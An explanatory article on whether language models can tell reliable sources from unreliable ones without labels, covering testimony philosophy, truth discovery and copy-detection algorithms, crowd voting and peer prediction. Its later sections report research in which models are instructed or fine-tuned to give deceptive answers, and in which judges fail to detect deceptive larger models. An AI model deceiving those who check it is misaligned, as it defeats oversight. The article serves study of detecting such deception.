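# Can AI models tell reliable sources from unreliable ones without being told what is true?

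## What does it mean to judge sources without a supervised signal?

A language model, the kind of computer program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from a very large collection of text to predict how a passage continues. The collection typically includes encyclopedias, newspapers, textbooks, forum posts, advertising and fiction, and the people who wrote them disagreed with one another. Nobody has marked most of their claims as true or false. Philosophers and, more recently, machine-learning researchers have asked whether a reader in that position could still work out whom to believe.

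To know which sources are reliable, a reader must know what is true, but on most subjects the reader has to rely on sources to learn what is true. For example, most texts that discuss the shape of the Earth describe a globe, while some websites and forum threads describe a flat disc and defend it at length. A reader who already knows that the Earth is round can conclude that a flat-Earth forum is a poor guide to astronomy, and a reader who already knows that the forum is a poor guide can discount its view of the Earth. A reader who knows neither has no basis for judging the forum or its claims.

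Suppose an encyclopedia and the forum each answer the same twenty yes-or-no questions about the Earth and disagree on every one. If the encyclopedia is right throughout, it scores 20 and the forum scores 0. If every answer in the key is reversed, the scores swap. More generally, a source that is right a share *r* of the time under one key is right a share 1 − *r* of the time under the reversed key. The sources' answers are the same in both cases, so a reader can't tell from them alone which key is correct. Now suppose the reader learns one answer from outside, say by travelling to Antarctica at midsummer and seeing whether the Sun stays up all night. That helps with the other nineteen questions only if a source that is right about one of them tends to be right about the rest.

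A *source* is anyone or anything that makes claims, such as a website, a newspaper, a person, a document or another model. Its *reliability* is the share of its claims, on a given kind of question, that are true. The kind of question matters because a source can be more reliable on some questions than on others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives the example of friends who are very dependable about their own taste in music but much less so about politics. A *label* is a mark, given from outside, that classifies a claim as true or false or a source as reliable or unreliable. A *supervised signal* is any information about truth or reliability that the learner gets from outside, including labels, human ratings and fact-checks. An *unsupervised* method uses only the claims, the sources and the text.

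Developers train language models in stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across the whole collection. Each prediction is scored against what people actually wrote, whether or not it is true, so on a flat-Earth forum "flat" is a good guess for the word after "the Earth is". In *fine-tuning*, developers train the model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts. According to *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), this stage still usually depends on people to demonstrate the behaviour they want or to pick the answers they prefer.

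### Truth, reliability and behaviour

Three separate questions are easy to confuse: whether a claim is true, whether its source is generally reliable, and whether a model acts on what it has learned about either.

A source's reliability doesn't settle whether a particular claim is true: a flat-Earth forum may give the date of the next eclipse correctly, and a good newspaper prints errors. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) separates the source from the claim by setting equally plausible facts against each other, so that a consistent preference for one side points to the source rather than the content. The researchers study *presumed* credibility, which comes from general assumptions about a source, and *reputed* credibility, which comes from what third parties report about it. Relying on reputed credibility is still circular, because the third party is also a source whose reliability has to be judged.

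A preference of this sort is a fact about the model and does not make the preferred source right. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models respond to conflicting evidence, explicitly cautions against treating sensitivity to cues as a measure of factual correctness. The researchers also warn that someone who knows which cues sway a model could steer its judgements with selective evidence or misleading descriptions of sources.

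Models can also identify the more reliable sources without consistently relying on them. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) gave models documents in the style of various sources, from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* down to fan fiction and unsigned conspiratorial rants, and warned them to discard the less trustworthy ones. When asked separately, all the models could correctly say which sources were better, but they did not consistently discard the worse ones. This gap was considerably smaller in "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The models tested date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the failure rates are dated.

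The subjects of these test documents are invented. In one pair, an encyclopedia-style article gives a fictional disability institute an annual budget of $11 billion, and a short story gives it $9.5 billion. Neither figure is true, so the "correct" answer is the one in the better source. The test is a fair measure of whether a model defers to the kind of source that Ahdritz and Kleiman rank higher, but not of whether it can find out what is true.

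### Where supervision enters unnoticed

Choosing a model's training text is a supervised signal, though a coarse one that applies to whole sources at a time. If a developer removes flat-Earth sites from the training collection and keeps astronomy textbooks, the resulting model will describe the Earth as round, but the developer, not the model, will have judged which sources to trust.

In *The philosophical misconception behind the LLM cult*, Brette calls this remedy naive for a further reason. Scientific texts also contradict one another, because theories replace earlier theories and rival ones coexist. Brette argues that a statistical model of inconsistent texts doesn't resolve the contradictions, but gives one answer or the opposite depending on the prompt, with apparent confidence either way. Brette concludes that larger models or collections cannot fix this. That conclusion seems too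 quick, because text also records who made a claim, in what setting and with what reply, and whether a model learns useful regularities from that information is a question for experiment. Brette is right, though, that choosing good books doesn't settle the disputes between them.

Human ratings can also give a model information about what is true. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score or compare a model's answers, and training shifts the model toward the answers they prefer. *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) presented the first draft of OpenAI's guidance for these raters on how its models should behave. In one example, a user raises the idea that the Earth is flat, and the ideal response reports the scientific consensus that it is roughly a sphere. When the user insists that it is flat, the ideal response says that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs, and OpenAI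 marks a reply that calls the claim a misconception as non-ideal. A rater who follows this guidance combines information about the Earth and about good manners in one score, and the model receives only that score. OpenAI asked for comments on how to determine factuality. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) wants the assistant to answer the flat-Earth question with "evidence-based information from reliable sources", which presupposes that somebody has already decided which sources are reliable.

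A supervised signal can also be wrong. Human ratings, for example, reflect what the raters found convincing, whether or not it is true. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that training on human feedback can produce false claims that people rate highly.

Lists of trusted outlets work in much the same way. For a version of their test with real news, Ahdritz and Kleiman used an existing collection in which the "real" articles come from Reuters and the "fake" ones from sites that PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, and Wikipedia had marked as unreliable. This is a sensible way to get thousands of labels with little effort, but each article gets its label from its outlet, so an accurate story on a site marked as unreliable counts as fake. A program that learned to reproduce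 these labels would therefore have learned the judgement of PolitiFact and Wikipedia's editors.

Supervision enters least visibly through the test set. Unsupervised elicitation methods draw out what a model treats as true without using labels, and Canavan and colleagues tried several of them, partly on school mathematics problems. Some of these methods search the model's internal activity for a direction that separates true statements from false ones, but the search doesn't determine which end of that direction means "true". Following earlier practice, Canavan and colleagues chose the end that scored better, which requires labels to compute. They similarly chose which layer of the network to read by finding where one of the methods performed best on the unmodified problems. They had also filtered the problems so that each question came with one correct and one incorrect solution, which requires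 knowing the answers.

Canavan and colleagues describe all these steps openly, and the steps involve little information. Choosing between the two ends of an axis takes a single bit, but the reader of the encyclopedia and the forum was missing that bit.

Grading a method with labels is less of a problem than training or tuning it with them, but a method that runs without labels can still need some to show that it works. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* reports that its method did better than human supervision at identifying an author's gender from a writing sample, and the comparison was possible only because the right answers were on record. No such record exists for the questions where unsupervised methods would be most useful. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the labels they used for grading would not be available for real tasks beyond human ability. Confidence in a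 method on such tasks has to come from its results on questions with known answers.

### Hume, Reid and Coady on testimony

Philosophers call this the problem of testimony, their word for learning from what others say. The classic statement is in *Of Miracles*, a chapter of David Hume's *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). Hume saw no necessary connection between a report and the fact it describes. He thought people trust witnesses because they have observed "the usual conformity of facts to the reports of witnesses", so trust should depend on how often reports have proved true. In his example, a hundred observations on one side and fifty on the other leave a doubtful expectation, while a hundred against one give a fairly strong assurance. If these were counts of a witness's true and false reports, the witness would be about 67% reliable in the first case and 99% in the second.

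Hume also listed signs that should make a hearer suspicious: witnesses contradict each other, are few or of doubtful character, have an interest in what they affirm, or speak with hesitation or too much vehemence. A reader could look for several of these in text alone. But relying on the signs still requires a record, because Hume took experience to be the final standard in all such disputes. For example, we learn to distrust witnesses who have a stake in their claims by catching some of them misleading people.

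The standard objection is that even if "we" have collectively found testimony to be reliable, any one person has checked very little of it and knows of everyone else's checks only because other people reported them. The Australian philosopher C. A. J. Coady pressed this objection in a 1992 book, and *Review of Coady, C.A. J. Testimony* restates it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with a chain of checks. I confirm what Alice told me by asking Bill, and confirm that Bill is honest by asking Carly. To check Carly, I must either go back to Alice or Bill, which is circular, or ask Donald, which starts a regress. No one has the time or means to check enough history, medicine and biology at first hand.

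Thomas Reid, another eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, had already offered an alternative. He thought people are naturally disposed to tell the truth, to believe what others tell them, and to sense when a speaker is not to be trusted. Philosophers who follow Reid hold that a hearer may believe a report unless there is some reason not to, even without knowing the speaker's track record. Their critics reply that this permits gullibility, since it would allow someone to believe an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website as long as there was no reason to doubt the post. That objection has some force for AI models trained on text from across the web.

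Coady went further than Reid and argued that testimony could not be mostly false, because nobody could learn a language unless testimony were largely reliable. The *Review of Coady, C.A. J. Testimony* responds with a thought experiment in which brains in vats, all wired to one simulated world, report honestly to each other about trees and fruit. They could teach one another a language, and their reports would match everything they experience, but the reports would be false. Even Coady's own argument guarantees reliability only for what is evident and observable. Whole communities can be wrong about theoretical matters and still understand one another.

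None of this has settled the issue. Shogenji, in *A Defense of Reductionism about Testimonial Justification of Beliefs*, defends the position usually credited to Hume against both the charge of circularity and the argument from language. Scholars also disagree about whether Hume held this position. O'Brien (2020), in *Humeanism and the epistemology of testimony*, describes the view that he did as standard, whereas *Is Hume really a reductivist?* argues that Coady misread Hume, and that Hume had no theory of testimony and thought, as Reid did, that people naturally accept what they hear.

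A more modest version of Hume's view withstands the objection better. It requires a hearer to show only that a particular speaker is reliable on a particular sort of subject, not that testimony in general is reliable. If a friend reports getting a puppy, the hearer can visit and look. Each visit is an *outside check*, a test of a claim that does not rely on what other sources say, and after a few visits the hearer has a record of the friend's reliability. A language model cannot make outside checks during pretraining. In its training data, a laboratory measurement appears only as a sentence that somebody wrote, in the same form as a rumour, so Coady's objection applies to the model more fully than to any human hearer.

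### The signals that remain

Even without labels or outside checks, text has structure that might separate good sources from bad, such as agreement between sources. If many sources that had no contact with one another all describe the Earth as a globe, the simplest explanation may be that it is one. Truth discovery algorithms build on this idea by estimating true answers and source reliability together from conflicting claims.

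A claim's usefulness for predicting other text is a less obvious signal. Airline timetables for the southern hemisphere, eclipse tables and satellite manuals make more sense if the Earth is round, and hardly any of their writers meant to take a side on its shape. A model that has to predict such texts may therefore gain from treating the Earth as round, whatever people claim on forums.

Arguments between sources can also help a reader judge them. Flat-Earth claims, for example, have drawn many published rebuttals, and a reader can check which side's points went unanswered. Two models can also be set to debate a question, defending opposite answers before a judge.

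The remaining signal is internal coherence, or how well a claim fits with everything else the model treats as true. Many methods of unsupervised elicitation depend on it. But a true claim can fit poorly with what one already believes. Hume describes an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost because they resembled nothing in his experience. Hume thought the prince reasoned justly, even though the reports were true.

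## Can agreement between sources show which of them are reliable?

The simplest way to use agreement is to count votes. In his jury theorem of 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet showed when this works. Suppose a group votes on a yes-no question and every voter has the same chance of being right. If that chance is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and it becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. With three voters who are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With 101 voters who are each right only 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

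The theorem requires voters to be right more often than wrong. If the 101 voters are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 2% of the time, far less often than a single voter. The voters must also be *independent*, meaning that, given the truth, one voter's error doesn't make another's more likely. A hundred websites that reprint one press release don't meet this condition, because they all repeat the same judgement.

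Counting votes also gives an encyclopedia and a flat-Earth forum equal weight. A reader who compares many sources on many questions might do better, because the pattern of agreement may show which sources deserve more weight.

### Weighing votes by track record

Truth discovery algorithms try to learn these weights from the claims themselves. Dawid and Skene (1979) proposed an early and influential method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They had patient records in mind, where observers make mistakes and the true answer may not be available. Their procedure alternates between estimating the answers from the observers' current scores and re-estimating the scores from those answers.

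Suppose three doctors each judge whether ten patients have an illness. All three agree about three patients. Doctor A disagrees with the other two about one patient, Doctor B about two and Doctor C about four. If we treat the majority view as a first guess at the truth, A is right about nine patients, B about eight and C about six.

The next round weights each doctor's vote by log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the doctor's score so far as a fraction. With natural logarithms, A gets a weight of 2.2, B 1.4 and C 0.4. A now outweighs B and C together, so the estimated answer switches to A's for the one patient on whom A disagreed with both. That raises A's score to ten and lowers B's to seven and C's to five. The new scores give new weights, and the procedure repeats until the results stop changing.

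Ten patients are too few to rate A infallible, as this simplified version does. Dawid and Skene's method instead assigns a probability to each possible answer, so A's diagnosis of the disputed patient would have a 60% probability of being correct after the first reweighting. The method also estimates a separate rate for each kind of error, which distinguishes a doctor who often misses the illness from one who often diagnoses it in healthy patients.

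The weight comes from probability theory. If a source is right with probability *p*, its "yes" multiplies the odds of "yes" by *p*/(1 − *p*). The factors from independent sources multiply, so their logarithms add, and each source's weight is the logarithm of its factor. A source that is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one that is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so its "yes" counts as evidence for "no".

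Weighting can matter even with few sources. If the three doctors really were right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time, their majority would be right 87.6% of the time, less often than A alone. The weighted vote would always match A's answer and so be right 90% of the time.

Computer scientists later applied the same idea to the web. TruthFinder, which Xiaoxin Yin, Jiawei Han and Philip Yu presented in 2007, scores websites by the facts they state and facts by the websites that state them. It rates a fact by the chance that at least one of the websites stating it is right. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava point out in *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009) that this calculation ignores the websites that state something else. If ten websites that are each right 60% of the time state a fact, the calculation rates it 99.99% likely to be true, even if ten equally reliable websites contradict it.

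Yin and colleagues knew about this overconfidence and added a factor to dampen it. The factor didn't dampen it enough when Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava ran a version of TruthFinder on listings from online bookstores. This version estimated the stores' average accuracy at 91%, whereas a check against book covers found it was 54%.

### Google's Knowledge-Based Trust

In the largest of these experiments, Google's *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) scored web pages by the correctness of the facts they state. Sixteen programs extracted 2.8 billion simple facts, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA", from more than two billion pages. The method first assumes that every page is right 80% of the time. It then estimates which facts are true, rescores each page by the average probability that its facts are true, and repeats.

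Many apparent errors came from the extraction programs, which misread pages far more often than the pages were wrong. In the researchers' example, four pages give Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan and two don't mention it. Five extraction programs of varying quality read the eight pages. If each reading counts as a vote, the USA and Kenya get twelve votes each. The researchers therefore estimated the programs' error rates along with the pages' reliability, which removes most of the false votes for Kenya.

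The method scored 119 million pages. To check the scores, the researchers picked 100 websites that scored above 0.9 and examined ten facts from each. They judged 85 of the sites trustworthy. Most of the others failed because their facts were trivial. For example, most of the facts from a site about Hindi films were that the films are in Hindi. Agreement on facts also gave information that popularity did not. Only 20 of the 85 trustworthy sites ranked highly on PageRank, Google's measure of how much other pages link to a page. Of 15 popular celebrity gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trustworthiness.

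The method's estimates improved when it started with outside information about the sources. Instead of starting every page at 80%, Dong and colleagues at Google tried basing each source's starting score on how many of its facts matched Freebase, a large public database. In the basic version of the method, this roughly halved the average squared error of the estimated probabilities, from 0.105 to 0.054. The researchers appear to have graded the results against the same Freebase-based standard, so part of the gain may come from that overlap.

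### What agreement can and cannot recover

If sources are independent, a reader can work out their reliability from how often they agree, with a little algebra. Suppose an almanac, a newspaper and a blog answer many yes-no questions. The almanac is right 90% of the time, the newspaper 80% and the blog 60%. Assume each source is as reliable when the true answer is yes as when it is no.

Two sources agree when both are right or both are wrong. The almanac and the newspaper therefore agree 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time. The almanac and the blog agree 58% of the time, and the newspaper and the blog 56%. A reader can observe these rates without knowing which answers are correct.

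Working back from agreement to reliability is easier if both are measured relative to a coin flip. For a source with reliability *p*, let *c* = 2*p* − 1. This is 1 for a source that is always right, 0 for a source that guesses and −1 for a source that is always wrong. For a pair of sources, let *m* = 2 × (agreement rate) − 1. If the sources are independent, *m* equals the product of their *c* values.

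Number the almanac 1, the newspaper 2 and the blog 3. The agreement rates give *m*₁₂ = 0.48, *m*₁₃ = 0.16 and *m*₂₃ = 0.12. Multiplying the almanac's two values and dividing by the third cancels the newspaper and the blog:

*c*₁² = *m*₁₂ × *m*₁₃ / *m*₂₃ = 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64

So *c*₁ is either +0.8 or −0.8, and the almanac is right either 90% or 10% of the time. The same calculation gives ±0.6 for the newspaper and ±0.2 for the blog. Every pair agrees more than half the time, so the three signs must match. The almanac, newspaper and blog are therefore right either 90%, 80% and 60% of the time, or 10%, 20% and 40% of the time. As with the encyclopedia and the forum, reversing the whole answer key changes nothing the reader can see, so more questions would not help distinguish these two possibilities.

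Asking more questions does make the size of the estimates more accurate. With only 100 questions, the observed agreement rate between the newspaper and the blog would typically be off by about five percentage points. If the reader observed 61% instead of 56%, the formula would put the almanac at about 80%. At 51%, it would give a *c*₁² well above 1, which is impossible. Reducing the typical error to half a point takes about 10,000 questions.

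The starting point of a truth discovery algorithm determines which of the two worlds it infers. Beginning with the majority's answers, or by treating every page as 80% accurate, assumes that most sources are right more often than wrong. *Knowledge-Based Trust* relies on the redundancy of the web "to break the symmetry", which works only if the repeated claims are mostly true. That is a reasonable assumption for birthplaces and capital cities, but a much less safe one for subjects on which most writers share a misconception.

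When questions have many possible answers, frequent agreement between sources seems to indicate that they are reliable. Suppose each question has one right answer and ten wrong ones, and sources that err pick a wrong answer at random. Two independent sources that are each right 90% of the time will agree on about 81% of questions, but two that are each right 10% of the time will agree on only about 9%.

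But agreement shows which sources are reliable only if their errors are scattered across different wrong answers. Dong and colleagues at Google use Obama's nationality to illustrate their calculation. If four pages give the USA and two give Kenya, each page is 60% reliable, and there are ten equally likely wrong answers, the probability that the USA is correct is 99.5%. If Kenya were the only possible wrong answer, the probability would be 69%. The right figure is probably somewhere in between, because a well-known false rumour that Obama was born in Kenya made that error much more likely than, say, Portugal.

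Agreement may also reveal something other than reliability. Suppose all three sources copied their answers from one textbook, each making independent copying errors. The algebra still works, but the 90%, 80% and 60% are now the rates at which the sources match the textbook. The source that copied most accurately gets the highest score, even if the textbook is wrong.

### When sources copy one another

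Copying does even more damage when only some of the sources do it. For example, the almanac might still be right 90% of the time, while the other two sources are a blog that is right 60% of the time and an exact copy of it. The almanac then agrees with each of them 58% of the time, and they always agree with each other. Now *m*₁₂ and *m*₁₃ are both 0.16 and *m*₂₃ is 1, so *c*₁² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 1 = 0.0256. Taking the positive sign, *c*₁ is 0.16, and the formula rates the almanac as 58% accurate and the blog and its copy as 100% accurate. A weighted vote would then choose the blog's answer whenever the sources disagree and be right 60% of the time.

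With only three sources, the agreement rates cannot reveal the mistake, because three independent sources with those reliabilities would produce the same rates. A fourth source allows a check, because if all four are independent, *m*₁₂ × *m*₃₄ must equal *m*₁₄ × *m*₂₃. The equality usually fails if one source copies another. But four sources that all follow one textbook would still pass this check.

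Copying is common on the web. In *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues mention a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false report of a second United Airlines bankruptcy, both of which spread across many sources. A reader who judged these stories by the number of sources reporting them would have become more confident in them with each copy.

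Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava look for shared errors as evidence that sources have copied. Most questions have one right answer and many wrong ones, so independent sources should rarely make the same mistake. If two students give the same strange wrong answer, they have probably copied, whereas a shared correct answer may only mean that they both knew it.

In their main test, the researchers started by assuming that a source errs on 20% of questions, that each question has 100 possible wrong answers, and that a copier copies 80% of its answers. Two independent sources would then give the same wrong answer on about one question in 2,500, compared with about one in six if one copies from the other. Each shared error therefore raises the odds that one source is copying by a factor of about 400. A shared correct answer raises those odds by a factor of only 1.2, and each disagreement lowers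 them by a factor of five.

This method is circular too, since a reader must know which answers are wrong to recognise a shared error. The algorithm again works in rounds. It estimates who copies whom, discounts the votes of likely copiers, chooses the answers with the most remaining votes, and uses those answers to look for copying again. In one of the researchers' examples, five sources list the employers of five computer scientists. The first source is right about all five and the second about three. The fourth and fifth copied the third, with a few changes, and together these three outvote the first two on three of the five people.

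The algorithm initially estimates an 87% probability of copying between the first two sources, which give the same answer for three people, and 99% for each pair in the other group. After one round of discounted voting, all the answers that the first two sources share appear to be correct, and the probability that one copied the other falls to 18%. The other three still share errors, so their estimated probability of copying stays high. This version gets four of the five employers right. A version that also weights sources by reliability gets all five, and estimates the sources' reliability at 97%, 61%, 40%, 40% and 21%. The true figures are 100%, 60%, 40%, 40% and 20%.

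The algorithm has to start looking for copying in the first round. If it began with a plain vote, the copied errors would win, so the copiers would appear to share only correct answers and the evidence of copying would disappear.

The researchers also tested the method on 24,364 listings from 877 online bookstores, which often disagreed about who had written a book. They checked the results against the covers of 100 books. A majority vote gave the right authors for 71% of them. Weighting stores by estimated reliability raised this to 79%, discounting copies raised it to 83%, and doing both raised it to 87%. Also treating similar author lists as partial agreement raised it to 89%. A vote among only the ten stores that others seemed to copy most was right for 58%, so how often a store was copied was a poor guide to its accuracy.

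In a simulation where four-fifths of the sources were copiers, algorithms that estimated reliability but ignored copying did worse than a simple majority vote, because they gave extra weight to whichever source had the most copies.

Copy detection has several limits:

- It works poorly on yes-no questions. With one possible wrong answer instead of 100, a shared error makes copying only about four times more likely, not 400. Two websites that both call the Earth flat may have copied from each other or may have reached the same error separately.
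- It is expensive, because the algorithm compares sources in pairs. According to Li, Dong and colleagues, in *Scaling up Copy Detection*, it can slow truth discovery down by a factor of ten to a hundred. *Knowledge-Based Trust* treated web pages as independent, and its researchers described copy detection across billions of sources as an open problem.
- It needs exact answers to compare. Lists of authors and employers are easy to match, but an article that paraphrases another leaves fewer traces.
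- Deliberate copiers can hide by varying their other answers. In one simulation, six of them were enough to overturn a true answer among 25 ordinary sources.

### When the majority is wrong

Even sources that never copy each other can share a misconception. In a standard example from *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021), real crowds are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and the majority often says yes. The capital is Harrisburg, but Philadelphia is much larger and more famous. Adding more voters of the same kind makes the majority even more likely to be wrong.

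Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a solution in 2017. They ask each person for an answer and for a prediction of what share of other people will give each answer. They then choose the answer that is *surprisingly popular*, meaning that more people give it than the crowd predicted on average. People who know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania usually also know that many others will think it is Philadelphia, while people who wrongly think it is Philadelphia have less reason to expect disagreement. The crowd therefore overestimates the share of "yes" answers, and "no" is more popular than predicted.

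*Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) sets out the procedure for a choice between two possible worlds, and a numerical example shows why it works. Suppose 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 65% would say yes even if it were not. Everyone knows these two figures and initially considers the two worlds equally likely. Nobody is certain which world is real, so everyone predicts that between 65% and 90% will say yes. By Bayes' rule, people who say yes predict about 80%, and people who say no predict about 71%. If Philadelphia is not the capital, 65% say yes, but the average prediction is 76%. Because fewer people say yes than predicted, the procedure correctly chooses "no". If Philadelphia were the capital, 90% would say yes, which is more than anyone predicted, so the procedure would correctly choose "yes".

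The argument holds only if people answer honestly and have realistic expectations about each other. Otherwise, the procedure can favour fringe beliefs. Suppose 98% of people say that the Earth is round and 2% say that it is flat. If those who say "round" wrongly expect everyone to agree with them, and those who say "flat" expect 95% to say "round", the average prediction for "round" is 99.9%. The actual figure is 98%, so "flat" is surprisingly popular, and the procedure chooses it.

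The idea is also difficult to apply to ordinary text, because most writers don't predict what others will say. Some do so indirectly, as when a writer begins "contrary to popular belief" and so predicts that others will disagree. A model could in principle learn from such phrases, but flat-Earth writers use them too, so the phrases alone don't show that a writer is reliable.

### Peer prediction

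Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, scores an answer by how much it helps to predict other people's answers. People don't have to state any predictions themselves. If a student's solution to a physics problem makes it easier to predict what the other students wrote, including their mistakes, the student probably understood the problem. An empty or invented solution would be less helpful for predicting the others.

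*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applied this to language models. Several models, the *participants*, answer the same question. A separate and often much smaller model, the *expert*, estimates how probable one participant's answer is, first without help and then given another participant's answer. The participant whose answer was given to the expert is scored by how much the logarithm of that probability rises, so doubling the probability adds about 0.69 to its score and halving it subtracts the same amount. The method repeats this for every pair and adds up the scores. It never uses the correct answer, and the expert doesn't need to be able to answer the question correctly.

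Qiu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, honest answering is an equilibrium, meaning that no participant can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. The basic proof assumes that all participants and experts share the same expectations about how answers relate to each other. The researchers call this assumption unrealistic, and they also prove an approximate version for participants and experts with differing expectations, as long as there are many of them and all come from the same population.

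"Honest" here means that a participant reports what it believes. If every participant believes that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, the honest answer is wrong but still earns a good score. The sign problem also applies here, because if every participant reversed every answer and the experts learned to expect it, the answers would predict each other just as well.

Rewarding honesty is also different from identifying it. By Bayes' rule, if the expert's probabilities are consistent, answer A raises the probability of answer B by the same factor as B raises the probability of A, so the score from a single pair can't show which of the two is honest. The theorem is about the incentives of participants trained on the scores, and the sources in a pretraining collection were never trained on them. Whether the scores identify honest answers from models that were not trained this way has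 to be tested by experiment.

Qiu and colleagues used 37,079 questions from 85 fields and used the correct answers only for grading. In the training experiment, they first lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), by fine-tuning it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then used peer prediction to score answers from four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of which they had told to deceive, and trained the fine-tuned model to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Asking a model to judge the answers directly worked less well, even when that model had 7 billion parameters.

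Peer prediction's advantage over direct judging was greatest when the participants were much larger than the model checking them. Direct judges did worse than chance at detecting deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, whereas peer prediction worked well even when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. The researchers suggest that a weak expert can't solve the question itself and has to rely on the answer it sees, so a misleading answer harms its prediction more and earns a lower score. The models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier and are far weaker than current ones.

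The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy varied widely by subject. It was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, 0.75 in physics, and 0.02 in the humanities. In general knowledge it was −0.56, so models with higher scores tended to be less accurate. This is a serious limitation for judging sources, because much of what they disagree about is general knowledge. The method may suit reasoning better because a correct derivation helps to predict the steps in other answers, while knowing one isolated fact is little help in predicting the next.

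The method can also fail when most participants are deceptive. In a test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers earned more than honest ones once half the participants were deceptive. A much smaller expert did better, but its results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. The method did pass a harder test that required more than counting similar answers, with three honest and three deceptive models from different families.

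The choice of expert matters greatly and is hard to make without labels. The correlation between scores and the correctness of individual answers was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter expert. The researchers recommend testing several experts on a small set of questions with known answers and keeping the best one, as they did, but this uses the known answers as supervision.

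## Do language models learn whom to trust simply by being trained on text?

Truth discovery algorithms keep a score for every source and revise it in rounds, but pretraining has no step that scores sources. The training program only computes a penalty from the probability the model gave to the next piece of text, then slightly adjusts the model's parameters to reduce that penalty. If a model comes to rely on some sources more than others, it must be because doing so made text easier to predict.

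The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right piece. In bits, it is 0 for a probability of 100%, 1 for 50%, and about 4.3 for 5%.

### What a predictor gains from tracking reliability

Suppose that 95% of the texts in a collection that complete the phrase "the Earth is" do so with "round" and 5% with "flat". A model that can't tell the texts apart does best by predicting the two words in those proportions, for an average penalty of 0.29 bits. A model that recognises a flat-Earth forum by its style reduces this penalty to almost zero. That gain comes from identifying who is writing, so it would be just as large if the Earth were flat.

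Learning the Earth's true shape also helps a model predict other text, because much of it, such as airline timetables, reflects that shape. A model that has absorbed an encyclopedia article with the Earth's correct dimensions will predict the flying times in a pilot's log better than one that has absorbed a flat-Earth map, which gives the wrong times for many southern routes. If other articles in the encyclopedia prove useful in the same way, the model might gain from absorbing the next one more readily. This is the best argument that prediction alone could teach a model whom to trust, but it applies only to claims whose consequences other people write down.

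*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) calculates the size of a related incentive. The paper proposes that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, if a text has just called the moon landing a hoax, a model should assign a higher probability to the text going on to call the Earth flat.

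In their simplified world, each text makes two statements about different subjects. With probability ρ both statements are true, and otherwise both are random picks from a very long list of answers. Suppose a model has memorised the right answers. If it also checks whether the first statement was true, it knows what kind of text it is reading and can predict the second statement better. The average saving in bits is

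*H*(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This is one bit if half of the texts are true but only 0.08 bits if 99% are, so the incentive is weak when false texts are rare.

Small models learned to do this even at 99%. They memorised the right answers within about 1,000 batches of training text, then gave them with near certainty whatever came before. After about 7,500 batches, they abruptly began to distinguish true first statements from false ones, and became less confident in the right answer after a false one. Llama 3, a much larger model trained on ordinary text, behaves similarly. After two false sentences, its 8-billion-parameter version gave the correct end of a sentence less than a quarter of the probability it gave after two true ones.

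In the simplified world, however, false answers are random and the "true" answer is the most frequent one. Flat-Earth writers don't pick answers at random, so a model could memorise both their answers and the usual ones, then track which set a text follows. This would help it equally whichever set was right.

The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is also thin. Ravfogel and colleagues used news articles in which annotators had marked each event as certain, possible or certainly false. Two events from the same article were both marked false about twice as often as chance would predict. But in labelling schemes of this kind, "false" means that the article presents the event as not having happened. An accurate report that "the talks did not take place" would count as false, so the result may show only that negative statements cluster.

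### The pull of common errors

The case against learning whom to trust by predicting text is that if most people who write about a subject share an error, a good predictor should reproduce it.

*TruthfulQA* (2021) tested language models on questions that many people answer wrongly, such as whether blood type affects personality. It called the resulting mistakes "imitative falsehoods". Larger models of that time generally did worse, and the paper judged that making models larger was unlikely to solve the problem. That judgement now looks too pessimistic, because *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) cites a follow-up which found that truthfulness rose again beyond a certain size. Developers have since also trained their models on human ratings, so the good answers of current chatbots are weak evidence of what learning to predict text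 achieves alone.

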